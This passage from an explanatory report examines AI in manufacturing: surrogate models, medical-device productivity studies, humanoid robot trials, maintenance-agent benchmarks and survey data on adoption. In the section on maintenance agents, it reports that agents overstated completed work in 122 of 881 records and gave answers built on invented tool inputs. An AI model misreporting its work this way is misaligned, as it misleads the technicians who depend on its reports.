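Retraining on ten simulations of the new type of vehicle cut the errors to between 0.08 and 0.49. But the earlier training often didn't help: the retrained surrogates were more accurate than new ones trained on the same ten simulations in only 17 of 40 comparisons. Retraining also made the surrogates worse at their original task, and one model's error on that task rose from 0.04 to 0.35. Nerrise and colleagues reduced this to 0.10 by mixing suitable old simulations into the retraining, with no loss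 of accuracy on the new vehicles. A carmaker that buys a ready-made surrogate should expect to run new simulations for each new class of vehicle.

An automated search makes these errors more dangerous. It looks for the shape with the lowest predicted drag, so it may pick one because the surrogate underestimates its drag. Leibovici and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping each dimension within the range in their data.

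A final simulation can reveal the surrogate's mistakes, but not errors in the simulation method itself. Thumiger and colleagues say their simulations can be inaccurate where air separates from the car's surface, and they plan to correct the surrogate with wind tunnel and track measurements. Engineers therefore need a physical test even when the surrogate and the simulation agree.

### Faster engineering, cheaper production or a better product

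Companies mostly advertise the time that surrogate models save. *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering* (Dotson, 2026) describes a crash-simulation model that the French AI company Mistral launched in December 2026. Engineers would use it to narrow down their designs, then crash-test real prototypes as before.

Johannes Brandstetter, who leads Mistral's work on AI for engineering, estimates that carmakers spend about 30% of development time on crash simulations, and that developing a car could take two years instead of three. But 30% of three years is less than 11 months, so even eliminating crash simulation would not save a year. Better designs might save more time by avoiding failed tests, but the two-year estimate is still optimistic.

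Engineers at the carmaker Stellantis say that simulations that used to run overnight now take minutes. *The best thing that you can do for your career* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that nearly everyone there who described such a gain also described checking the AI's work. Stellantis wants to cut development from four years to 24 months, starting with two models in 2027, but it has not yet shown that it can.

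Faster development saves engineers' time and gets a product to customers sooner, but it doesn't help the plant's workers make each unit faster. If the engineers work elsewhere, the plant's output per worker may not change, although the company as a whole needs fewer hours per product.

A design that needs less material raises the plant's value added directly, just as scrapping less steel does. A better product can also raise value added. If customers paid 1% more for the hypothetical plant's $40 million of goods, the plant would earn another $400,000 and its value added would rise by 2.7%. However, official statistics count this as more output only if statisticians recognise that the product has improved. Otherwise, they record it as a price rise.

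The same design improvement can sometimes be used to make a product either better or cheaper. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) cites an estimate from Mercedes-Benz that lowering an electric car's drag coefficient by 0.01 adds about 2.5% to its long-distance range. The carmaker could advertise the longer range or fit a slightly smaller, cheaper battery. Finding such an improvement takes an accurate surrogate model, because for a car with a drag coefficient of 0.25, a change of 0.01 is 4%, which is as large as the average error of the weakest model that Thumiger and colleagues tested.

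### The disavowed study of materials discovery

A widely discussed paper seemed to show that AI greatly increased the output of a company's researchers. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. The paper claimed that teams using an AI tool at a large American company found 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

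These figures can no longer count as evidence. After a confidential review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint server that hosted the paper to mark it as withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledges, had reported concerns to MIT, and they say that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion.

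MIT has not released the outcome of the review, citing student privacy laws, so the public does not know exactly what went wrong. The statement means that the paper provides no evidence for or against the usefulness of AI in finding materials.

### AI inside medical devices

Many products on the market contain machine learning models. In the United States, companies need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI-enabled medical devices. The FDA's list of these devices had 1,247 entries by December 2025, including 956 for radiology.

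*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) uses this list to study whether selling such devices raises a firm's labour productivity. It includes firms with at least one cleared device in radiology, cardiovascular medicine or neurology, whether or not the device uses AI, and links the FDA's records to patents, scientific papers and company accounts. The main analysis covers 2012 to 2025.

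Simply comparing firms with and without AI devices would be misleading, because productive firms may have more money to develop AI. Shermatov and colleagues therefore used three stages:

1. Predict how much a firm collaborates on AI research from its number of AI publications and its distance from the nearest AI research hub.
2. Predict how many AI devices the firm has introduced from that collaboration and its earlier AI patents.
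3. Estimate how value added per employee changes with the predicted number of devices, controlling for capital, employment, patents, country, industry and year.

The publications, distance and patents serve as instrumental variables, which are factors that influence the introduction of AI devices but are assumed to affect performance only through it. The researchers also estimated all three stages jointly, using the actual number of devices. The table shows the change in the logarithm of value added per employee for each additional device, so 0.029 means an increase of about 2.9%.

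| | Up to 500 employees | More than 500 employees | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages estimated in sequence | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Stages estimated jointly | 0.103 | −0.015 | 0.153 |

For small firms, the estimated gain is statistically significant with both methods, but the joint estimate is more than three times as large as the other. For large firms, the gain disappears in the joint estimate, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.23 to 0.20, so it doesn't rule out a substantial gain or loss.

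The figures for all firms are higher than those for small and large firms separately, whichever method is used. This suggests that the figures for all firms partly reflect other differences between small and large firms. The full-sample estimates also fail a statistical test of whether the instruments are valid, so the estimates for small firms are more trustworthy.

Another version of the analysis estimates the effect of having introduced any AI device, with a coefficient of 0.847 for small firms and 1.617 for all firms. Taken literally, these coefficients imply that going from no chance of introducing a device to certainty would multiply productivity by 2.3 in small firms and by five in the full sample. Earlier research that Shermatov and colleagues cite found gains of 6% to 18% from product innovation in several European countries. Such a large effect from AI devices is hard to believe,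 so the estimates probably also reflect other advantages of the firms that make them.

The instruments may not remove these advantages. A firm that publishes AI research and files AI patents may also employ more skilled people, use AI in its own operations or sell other successful products, any of which could raise productivity without an AI-enabled device. Distance from a research hub depends less on the firm's quality, but it had almost no measurable effect on collaboration, so the results depend mainly on the firm's own publications and patents. The link between publications and collaboration is also partly automatic, because the researchers measured collaboration by counting outside institutions on a firm's AI papers, which gives a firm with no such papers a score of zero.

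Shermatov and colleagues also couldn't compare each firm with itself before and after it introduced a device, because many firms appear only once in the data. Only 433 of the 5,652 firms they found in the company database had the accounts needed to estimate productivity. If those 433 differ from the rest, the results may not apply to the whole industry.

Even if the gain for small firms is real, it may not come from the factory floor. A company that charges more for a scanner because it contains AI can raise its value added per employee while the same workers build the same number of scanners.

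## What do learning robots and language-model agents add in factories?

About 4.66 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2024, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited in Hannover Messe's *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results* (2026). Most of these robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed, but newer ones use machine learning to choose their movements from camera images. Language-model agents search manuals, fetch sensor readings and draft work orders.

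### From programmed motions to learned ones

An engineer programs a conventional welding robot by moving its arm to each point along the weld, physically or in a simulation, and storing the positions. The controller calculates the joint movements between them, and the robot repeats the path thousands of times, typically to within a fraction of a millimetre. If a part is five centimetres out of position, the robot welds the wrong spot, so the plant needs fixtures that hold every part in the same place. A camera can correct for small shifts, but an engineer still has to program what the robot does with each kind of part.

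A learned policy is a model that calculates the next movement from what the robot senses now:

aₜ = π(imagesₜ, joint anglesₜ, instruction)

Here π is the policy and aₜ is the action at step t, such as a small turn of each joint and whether to close the gripper. The robot carries out the action, takes new images and calculates the next action, many times a second. In a vision-language-action model, the policy builds on a network already trained on images and text, which helps it connect an instruction such as "put the bracket in the blue tray" with the camera images. UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, uses such a model in its Walker S3 (Faisal, 2026, *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries*).

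Developers often train a policy by imitation. People steer the robot through the task while software records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce

Σ ‖π(observationₜ, instruction) − demonstrated actionₜ‖²

over all the recorded steps. The weakness of this method is that errors build up. A slightly wrong movement puts the gripper where no demonstration ever put it, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. Developers can add demonstrations of how to recover, or let the robot practise with reinforcement learning.

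Robots also struggle in unfamiliar surroundings. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoids from the American company Figure completed 56% of household tasks in 30 homes they had not seen before, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Homes vary much more than workstations, so a factory robot could do far better, but it may need new training when the product changes.

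### What a production line requires

A robot on a production line has to produce the same result all day, not just once as in a demonstration. Its cycle time, the time it takes per operation, also has to be short enough to keep up with the neighbouring stations. Suppose a robot takes 24 seconds per operation, and each failure stops it for three minutes while a technician clears the problem. Each stop then takes as long as 7.5 operations.

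| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 operations | Technician's time | Total time for 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 2 h 30 min | 9 h 10 min |
| 99% | 10 | 30 min | 7 h 10 min |
| 99.9% | 1 | 3 min | 6 h 43 min |

A robot that attempts 1,000 operations a shift with a 99% success rate still leaves about 10 failures for someone to handle. At 95%, it cannot finish the work in eight hours. Success rates also multiply across steps, so a job with five steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds only about 95% of the time.

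How much a failure disrupts production depends on whether the robot recovers and how quickly. If it detects a dropped part and picks it up within ten seconds, the line may lose nothing, but if it misses the drop, the next machine may close on an empty fixture or a crooked part. The plant also needs high uptime, the share of planned hours in which the robot is ready to work. Charging, overheating and worn joints all reduce it.

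Conventional robots usually work behind fences, with switches that stop them when someone enters. A robot that shares an aisle with people has to slow down or stop in time even if its learned policy makes a mistake, so it needs safety controls that don't depend on the policy. Walking robots are harder to stop safely because they can fall over when an emergency stop cuts their power.

### Humanoids and other learning robots at work

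UBTech has given one of the few numerical comparisons between humanoid robots and people. According to Hannover Messe, its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control.

Newer results for other robots come from Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (July 2026), Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (August 2026) and Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (August 2026).

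| Robot and site | Task | Status | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoid, BMW plant in South Carolina | Moving components from containers to trolleys | Trial | Slower than people |
| Unitree's robots, car factories | Simple assembly | Limited use since 2024 | Less efficient than people |
| Aitu's robots, Chinese garment factories | Separating and positioning fabric | Production trials | Separated 97% of pieces, for one product and fabric |
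| PIABOT's G2, electronics manufacturer | Not specified | Eight-hour trial | 2,283 tasks without an error |
| PIABOT's G2, seat-belt parts line | Tapping holes in aluminium parts | Work at a single station | As little as 12.9 seconds per cycle; a worker took about 18 |

The seat-belt robot is the only one here reported to work faster than a person. Cutting the time per part from 18 seconds to 12.9 would yield 40% more parts an hour. However, 12.9 seconds is the robot's best time, not its average, and conventional automation can often tap holes in identical parts too.

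PIABOT's electronics trial is good evidence of reliability over one shift. With no errors in 2,283 tasks, the true error rate is probably below about 0.13% (a standard 95% upper bound is 3 divided by the number of tasks). But the company chose which trial to publicise, and one shift is too short to test the effects of wear or a change of product.

At Aitu's 97% success rate, there would be 30 failures per 1,000 pieces. The company says more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets quality standards, so at least 95% of pieces come out right. It estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. The payback time depends on how often someone has to step in, and Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots cannot yet run a whole production flow without people.

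Handling objects is a bigger obstacle for factory robots than moving quickly. A humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in August 2026, well under the human record, but reflections and dust can interfere with the cameras robots use to handle objects, and soft materials change shape in the gripper. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says the company's factory robots also need retraining for each new task, which has held back wider use.

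Few humanoid robots work in factories so far. Counterpoint Research estimates, according to Gasgoo, that makers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, with 12.8% going to manufacturing. That is roughly 2,800 robots, or one for about every 1,700 industrial robots already in operation, and some may still be in trials.

Announcements about future scale don't show that robots are already doing production work. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, Koetsier (2026) interviews the president of Hexagon Robotics about moving its Aeon humanoid beyond pilots. UBTech opened a plant in September that can build 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), but that figure measures the plant's capacity, not how many robots are doing useful work.

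UBTech's newest robot, the Walker S3, is lighter than the S2 and can run for up to eight hours on a charge. Gasgoo's *UBTECH Unveils New-Generation Walker S3, Edge Computing Power Reaches 2,070 TOPS* (2026) notes that these are official specifications and that the robot's stability on production lines remains to be seen. The specifications include no comparison with human workers, so they do not update Tam's figure of 30% to 50%.

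Most of these projects are still pilots, where the developer's engineers may be on hand and people can take over when the robot stops, whereas in regular production later stations depend on the robot's output every shift. Lou expects companies to test robots in single processes from 2026 to 2028, and coordinated use across several tasks to start growing between 2028 and 2030.

A robot slower than a person can still raise labour productivity, because the robot does not count as a worker. A robot 40% as productive as a person would produce 1.2 times as much in three shifts as the person does in one. The plant would need to keep it charged and have someone available at night to deal with failures. Whether the robot is profitable depends on its price and on what else could do the job.

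Humanoid robots' main competitors are often simpler machines. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs. Humanoids make the most sense where a plant was laid out for people, jobs change often and rebuilding the line would be expensive, but learned policies are least reliable in those same conditions.

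### What earlier robots did for productivity

The best-known estimate for conventional robots comes from the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels. In *Robots at Work* (2018), they studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, when the number of robots per hour of labour more than doubled. They estimated that this increase added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5% over the 14 years. Total factor productivity also rose, so the gain did not come only from workers having more capital.

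Industries that buy robots may have been growing faster anyway. Graetz and Michaels therefore used instrumental variables based on how much of an industry's work consisted of tasks robots could do, such as welding or handling. This approach helps only if those industries had no other reason for unusual productivity growth, such as other machines suited to the same tasks.

The estimate shows that robots can measurably affect whole economies once companies use them in large numbers. It provides little evidence about the effect of humanoids, because it covers machines already proven in well-defined jobs. Learning robots might eventually add more by doing jobs that conventional robots cannot, but few have yet been shown to do so.

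### How agents use manuals, sensor records and work orders

A language-model agent combines a language model with tools, such as a search engine for manuals or a program that fetches sensor data. If a technician asks why a pump is drawing more power than last month, the agent might look up the normal range in the manual, fetch the readings, run an anomaly detector and search old work orders for the last repair. After each step, software adds the result to the model's input, and the model either calls another tool or writes an answer. The agent may finish by drafting a work order for a planner to approve. It would normally call a separate prediction model to estimate the pump's remaining useful life (RUL).

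The agent could reduce the time spent searching and the number of missed warnings. But it can make mistakes even when every tool works, for instance by reading the history of the wrong pump.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of such agents. It has 141 questions and tasks, which a team mostly from IBM developed with reliability engineers over 18 months. The data include 2.3 million sensor readings, descriptions of failure types and 4,200 work orders from 11 years. Four specialised agents fetch sensor data, match failures to sensors, make forecasts and handle work orders. The equipment is chillers and air-handling units in a data centre. Factories use such machines too, but the test does not cover production.

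Some questions have no straightforward answer. In one, the agent must forecast the energy use of a chiller that was switched off in the preceding days. A good agent should report that the data are insufficient instead of inventing a number.

Patel and colleagues compared two ways of organising the work. In one, a supervising model calls specialist agents step by step and can use their output to choose the next step. In the other, a model plans all the steps in advance.

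| Model | Step by step | Planned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 (OpenAI) | 65% of tasks completed | 38% |
| llama-4-maverick (Meta) | 59% | 46% |
| llama-4-maverick, with specialists able to ask questions | 66% | – |

Planning in advance did worse because an early mistake could spoil everything after it. Letting the specialists ask for clarification helped llama-4-maverick about as much as switching to a better model would have. llama-4-maverick also graded the answers, including its own, so its one-point lead over gpt-4.1 means little. The researchers chose it as the grader because it agreed with human experts more than gpt-4.1 did.

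In 881 records of agents at work, the researchers found 160 cases of poor recovery from errors and 122 in which the agent overstated what it had completed. Overstatement is especially dangerous in maintenance because if an agent wrongly reports that it has scheduled a repair, nobody may look at the machine until it breaks.

Better access to data can prevent many other errors. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) found that agents invented equipment names, miscounted events and made up sensor readings. The researchers moved the data into a knowledge graph, a database that stores machines, sensors and failures as linked items. GPT-4 then only had to write a query, and the database did the counting. GPT-4's score on 139 of the tasks rose from 65% to 82–83%.

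Handwritten rules with no language model scored 99%, but Mandarapu and Kunkunuru wrote them for this benchmark, so a plant should not expect the same score. Both researchers work for the company that develops the graph database, but their result is plausible because databases count more reliably than language models do.

### Newer models and unfamiliar tasks

The AssetOpsBench scores above are for models released in 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues from the University of Michigan and General Motors tested some newer models in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026). They gave agents access to software that monitors ultrasonic welding, which joins metal parts in battery packs by vibrating them together. A typical task was to find which of eight welds was made with the most worn tool. Each agent attempted each of six tasks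 three times, and a program checked whether each answer was exactly right.

OpenAI's gpt-4.1, which led the original AssetOpsBench comparison, did worst here, with only seven of 18 attempts right. Its gpt-4.1-mini got 12 right and o4-mini 17. Three newer models, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, got all 18 right. But 18 attempts are too few to establish the 99.9% reliability that a busy line might need, especially since they repeated the same six tasks.

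The researchers traced 15 failures in detail, and all came from how the agents used the tools. Some agents skipped welds. Others loaded all eight welds at once and then named the first on the list. Others invented inputs for a tool and answered despite the error messages. Because the final answer was a plausible weld number, a technician who saw only that answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

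An agent that accurately reports what the monitoring software says can also pass on the software's errors. When the researchers tested the software under conditions left out of its training, it classified tool wear correctly 92% of the time but the metal's surface only 57% of the time. The test of the agents counted an answer as correct if it matched the software's output, even when the software was wrong.

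Language-model agents still struggle with vague maintenance questions. In *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the best agent completed 80.8% of 99 maintenance tasks, and most of its failures came from calling tools in the wrong order or stopping too early. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests with the same benchmark. Success fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when questions were as vague as those operators often ask, and from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors.

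Scores on known tasks may not identify the best system. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a 2025 contest based on AssetOpsBench that attracted 149 teams and tested them on new wordings of the same kinds of tasks. The correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 in the planning part and −0.13 in the execution part. The execution comparison included only 13 teams, so the true correlation could be moderately positive. A plant choosing an agent would do better to test candidates on its own machines and its technicians' questions.

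Agents can also build prediction models themselves. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents data from some machines and up to two hours to write a program that would work on others. The 24 data sets covered bearings, batteries, engines and other equipment. The score was

S = 100 × max(0, 1 − E/B)

where E is the program's error and B the average error of two simple models, so 50 means half the error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 43.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 39.7. Software that automatically selects and tunes conventional models scored less than half as much as Astra.

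A model trained on one machine often does poorly on another, so a plant could have an agent build a new model for each machine. The agent would still need records of past failures, and someone would have to check its work, because about one in 11 of Astra's programs did worse than the simple models. Plants that cannot send data off site would need a model that runs on local hardware, and the two small enough to do so, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, averaged only 16.5 and 14.3.

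### Combining images, text and sensor data

Some developers train a single model on several kinds of data. *VLT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model for predicting failures and diagnosing faults. One branch reads the sensor measurements over time. A second turns the measurements into a coloured image of their patterns and frequencies, in which a damaged bearing may leave a recognisable mark. A third reads text about the machine and its operating conditions. The model combines the three, and training limits the influence of any branch that learns much faster than the others.

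Wang and colleagues report that their model outperformed competing models on 11 tasks involving engines, batteries and bearings, including tests with few examples. But the images come from the same sensor readings, as does much of the text, which lists statistics such as the average and the trend. The study therefore does not show how much a model would gain from information the sensors lack, such as a photograph of a cracked housing or a technician's note about a strange smell. One extension of AssetOpsBench adds visual inspection, with 22 tasks.

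Evidence from working plants is thin. Patel, Zhou and colleagues also tried their agents on 42 tasks from a system in live use, and a domain expert judged more than 90% of the results correct. The agents completed only 26.7% of 15 tasks about compressor faults in metro trains. IndustryWeek's *Rockwell's Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026) reports that the automation company Rockwell uses AI agents alongside older machine learning at its Singapore factory, which shows adoption but not a gain in output. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges having no data linking benchmark rankings to results in use, such as how often operators overrule an agent or whether incidents become rarer.

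## How many manufacturers use AI, and what holds the others back?

In a 2021 US Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 factories, 22.8% reported using AI in some form (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*). Newer surveys have fewer questions and count different things, so the exact increase since then is unknown.

### The 2021 plant survey

The Census Bureau asked plant managers how far each of six functions, from production scheduling to sales forecasting, relied on AI. It also listed technologies, such as machine vision, speech recognition, automated guided vehicles and AI-enabled robots, and asked how much of direct production each covered. McElheran and colleagues explain that some managers know their forecasting software includes AI but not what kind, while others have trained a machine-vision model and look for that term. A plant counted as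 a user if it used AI in any listed function or technology, but not if it was only testing or piloting a technology.

Some earlier research counted only the use of specific AI technologies. *AI adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that fewer than 6% of American firms, across all industries, used any of five such technologies in a 2018 survey. A similar definition lowers the 2021 rate for plants from 22.8% to 13%. About 10% of all plants reported AI only in answer to the broader questions. Some of these plants had probably bought software that learns but didn't know which technique it used. Others may have called ordinary forecasting software AI.

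McElheran and colleagues think managers rarely overlooked AI in their software. Their reason is that most managers reported predictive analytics, and people who notice analytics would probably notice AI too. This argument is only partly convincing, because a manager can see a forecast on a screen without knowing whether a learning algorithm produced it.

The survey also measured how heavily plants relied on each technology:

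| Technology | Plants with any use | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|
| Information in digital form | 91% | 64% |
| Descriptive statistics, such as dashboards | 73% | 52% |
| Predictive analytics | nearly 65% | 30% |
| AI, all questions | 22.8% | about 8% |
| AI, narrower definition | 13% | 2.3% |

Intensity accounts for how much of a plant's work relied on the technology. Dividing it by the share of plants using the technology suggests that plants with AI relied on it for about a third of the relevant work, and plants with predictive analytics relied on that for nearly half. These figures are rough because the answer "up to 50%" could mean one machine or half the plant.

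Most plants in 2021 therefore had digital records and software that made forecasts from them, but no software they recognised as AI. A general lack of digital data can't explain this gap, though many plants may have lacked the right data, such as records of failures or labelled images of defects.

The sample also leans towards large plants, which use AI more. Its plants averaged about 170 employees. Unless the researchers reweighted the answers, the share of all America's roughly 300,000 plants using AI was probably below 22.8%.

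### Newer figures from the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau also runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is much more current. Its sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses is split into six groups that each report every 12 weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The main AI question is whether the business used AI in the last two weeks.

Before November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau's question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), this wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting e-mails. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", so a manufacturer that uses a chatbot only for marketing now counts.

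*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the rate of AI use in manufacturing was 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, higher under the new wording, which implies a rise from about 4.7% to 12.2%. If the wording caused the whole increase, about three in five manufacturers that used AI in late 2025 used it only outside production.

In professional services, the rate rose by only 47%. The difference makes sense because a manufacturer who drafts an advertisement with AI isn't using it to produce goods, whereas drafting a report is part of a consultant's service.

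Data on particular functions also suggest that office use is more common than production use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of businesses with AI used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development and 41% for information technology. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. But these figures cover all industries, including many businesses that don't make goods, so they probably understate how often manufacturers with AI use it in production.

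By February 2026, 13.9% of manufacturers used AI in some business function, according to *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* (Kronenberg, 2026), published by the software company Digit and based on the Census data. Kronenberg calculates that the rate had risen by 12.1 points since September 2023, but more than half of that rise coincided with the change in wording.

Small movements in the manufacturing rate mean little, since the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) puts the standard errors of the survey's industry figures at about 1 to 3 points. Chance could easily explain the rate's rise of 2.7 points in October 2025 and its fall of 2.2 points in December, though Kronenberg suggests that holiday sales may be the cause.

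The manufacturing rate has probably risen since February. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) lists the Bureau's figures for all businesses, which rose from 18.2% in late February to 24.6% in early October. If manufacturing grew in proportion, its rate would have been about 19% by then, but this is an extrapolation.

The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in response to an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The examples in the question now include computer vision for quality control, so some manufacturers might think of systems they had overlooked. The new wording seems to have made little difference among all businesses. The rate was 24.2% in the first survey that used it and 25.0% in the next.

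### Why the surveys do not form a trend

In American manufacturing, 22.8% of plants used AI in 2021, and 13.9% of firms used it in 2026. These figures don't show that AI use fell, because a share of plants isn't comparable to a share of firms. For example, if one firm runs 20 plants, all with AI, and 80 other firms run one plant each, without AI, then 20% of plants use AI but only 1.2% of firms do.

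Firms in the newer survey also tend to be small. Allen notes that about 57% of all American firms have fewer than five employees, and the survey's sample largely mirrors the mix of firms in the economy. Each firm counts equally in the result, whether it is a three-person machine shop or a carmaker.

The way the Bureau asks about AI also matters. In 2021, managers went through lists of functions and technologies, which may have reminded them of AI they would otherwise have forgotten. The newer survey has a single question about current use, and in late 2025, 10% to 11% of businesses answered that they did not know. The 2021 survey was mandatory, and 68% of plants responded. Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of businesses responded to the newer survey between November 2025 and February 2026.

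These differences could make the newer rate too low by comparison, but counting office chatbots raises it. There is no simple way to correct for all these effects.

Other surveys find much higher rates. In August 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked firms in and around New York City whether they had used AI in the past six months, according to Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn't rapidly replacing jobs yet*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) surveys workers instead of firms and covers only generative AI.

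| Survey | Unit | What counts | Share in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census plant survey, 2021 | Plants | AI in any listed function or technology | 22.8% |
| Business Trends, autumn 2025 | Firms | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks | about 4.7% |
| Business Trends, late 2025 | Firms | AI in any business function, last two weeks | about 12.2% |
| Business Trends, February 2026 | Firms | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 13.9% |
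| New York Fed, August 2025 | Firms in the New York area | AI in the business, past six months | 26% |
| Bick and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | Workers | Generative AI used for work | 47.7% |

Nearly half of manufacturing workers can use generative AI, while a much smaller share of manufacturers report using AI, because large firms use it more and employ most of the workers. Staff may also use a chatbot that their company has not formally adopted. Manufacturers also employ accountants, engineers and salespeople, so we can infer little about the shop floor from the 47.7% figure.

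Estimates of AI adoption also depend on which firms are surveyed. The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 313 Texas firms were using AI in May 2026, with lower use among manufacturers than service firms.

Europe's main survey, run by the European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, covers 157,000 businesses with at least ten workers, counting both employees and self-employed people (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because it leaves out the smallest businesses, its rates are not directly comparable with the American rates for firms. The survey asked about seven types of AI technology until 2025, when it added an eighth, which could raise that year's European rate without any business changing what it does.

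### Which plants use AI

Larger plants and larger firms are more likely to use AI. Kronenberg finds that 28.8% of larger American manufacturers use it, 2.3 times the rate among smaller ones.

McElheran and colleagues explain this mainly by economies of scale. Training a model can be expensive, but using it on one more part costs almost nothing. An inspection model that costs $200,000 to develop works out to 20 cents a part for a plant that makes a million parts, and $4 a part for a plant that makes 50,000. The advantage is smaller if the large plant has to retrain the model for each machine or product.

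McElheran and colleagues also compared plants' use of AI after allowing for size, industry and production method. Plants that spent more on cloud computing used more AI, but plants with more computers and servers of their own did not. Predictive analytics and AI often went together, but far from always. Plants that relied more on descriptive statistics tended to use less AI, perhaps because some plants that adopted AI had replaced their older dashboards with it.

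Plants with process-focused routines, such as tracking performance indicators and setting production targets, used more AI, while those with strong people-focused routines, such as tying pay to targets, promoting people for performance and quickly moving or dismissing weak performers, used less. Process-focused plants may find it easier to adopt AI because they already measure their work and know which problems they want to solve. Unionised plants also used more AI, so unions do not seem to have prevented adoption.

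Plants that had been more productive in 2019 did not use more AI in 2021. McElheran and colleagues conclude that organisational readiness is a key barrier to adoption. That is plausible, but the survey can't show whether readiness came before the decision to use AI. A plant might, for example, move its data to the cloud because it has already decided to use AI.

### What holds the others back

In the 2021 survey, plant managers also reported what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. About 43% named cost, 28% the difficulty of finding a use for it, and 12% a lack of AI expertise at the plant. Another 9% named employees' attitudes, and only about 1% named uncertainty about regulations or industry standards. Nearly 6% reported no barriers and said their plant used AI widely. McElheran and colleagues also use the answer about lack of expertise to estimate AI's effect on productivity.

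These shares add up to about 99%, so each manager apparently chose one main barrier. If so, the 12% leaves out plants that lacked expertise but considered cost a bigger problem. Cost and expertise are also hard to separate, since a plant without experts can usually hire some if it is willing to pay. Many plants that already used AI must have named a barrier too, because 22.8% used it and fewer than 6% reported no barriers.

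Having no clear use for AI may be a good reason not to adopt it, for example if a plant's machines are cheap to replace and its simple controllers already work well. But a manager may also see no use for AI because nobody at the plant knows what it can do, and in that case the barrier is a lack of expertise.

Newer surveys do not rank cost as the top barrier, but they did not ask manufacturers the same question. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* uses Business Trends and Outlook Survey answers from November 2025 to February 2026. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI, the most common reason was that AI did not apply to them, followed by a lack of knowledge about what it can do, and both were more common than concerns about cost.

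Generative AI may be part of the reason, because a business can try a chatbot without buying sensors or connecting old machines. But the difference may come from who answered, since the North Carolina figures cover all industries and leave out businesses that already plan to use AI. Those businesses might include manufacturers still saving up for an inspection system, so cost could remain a serious barrier in factories.

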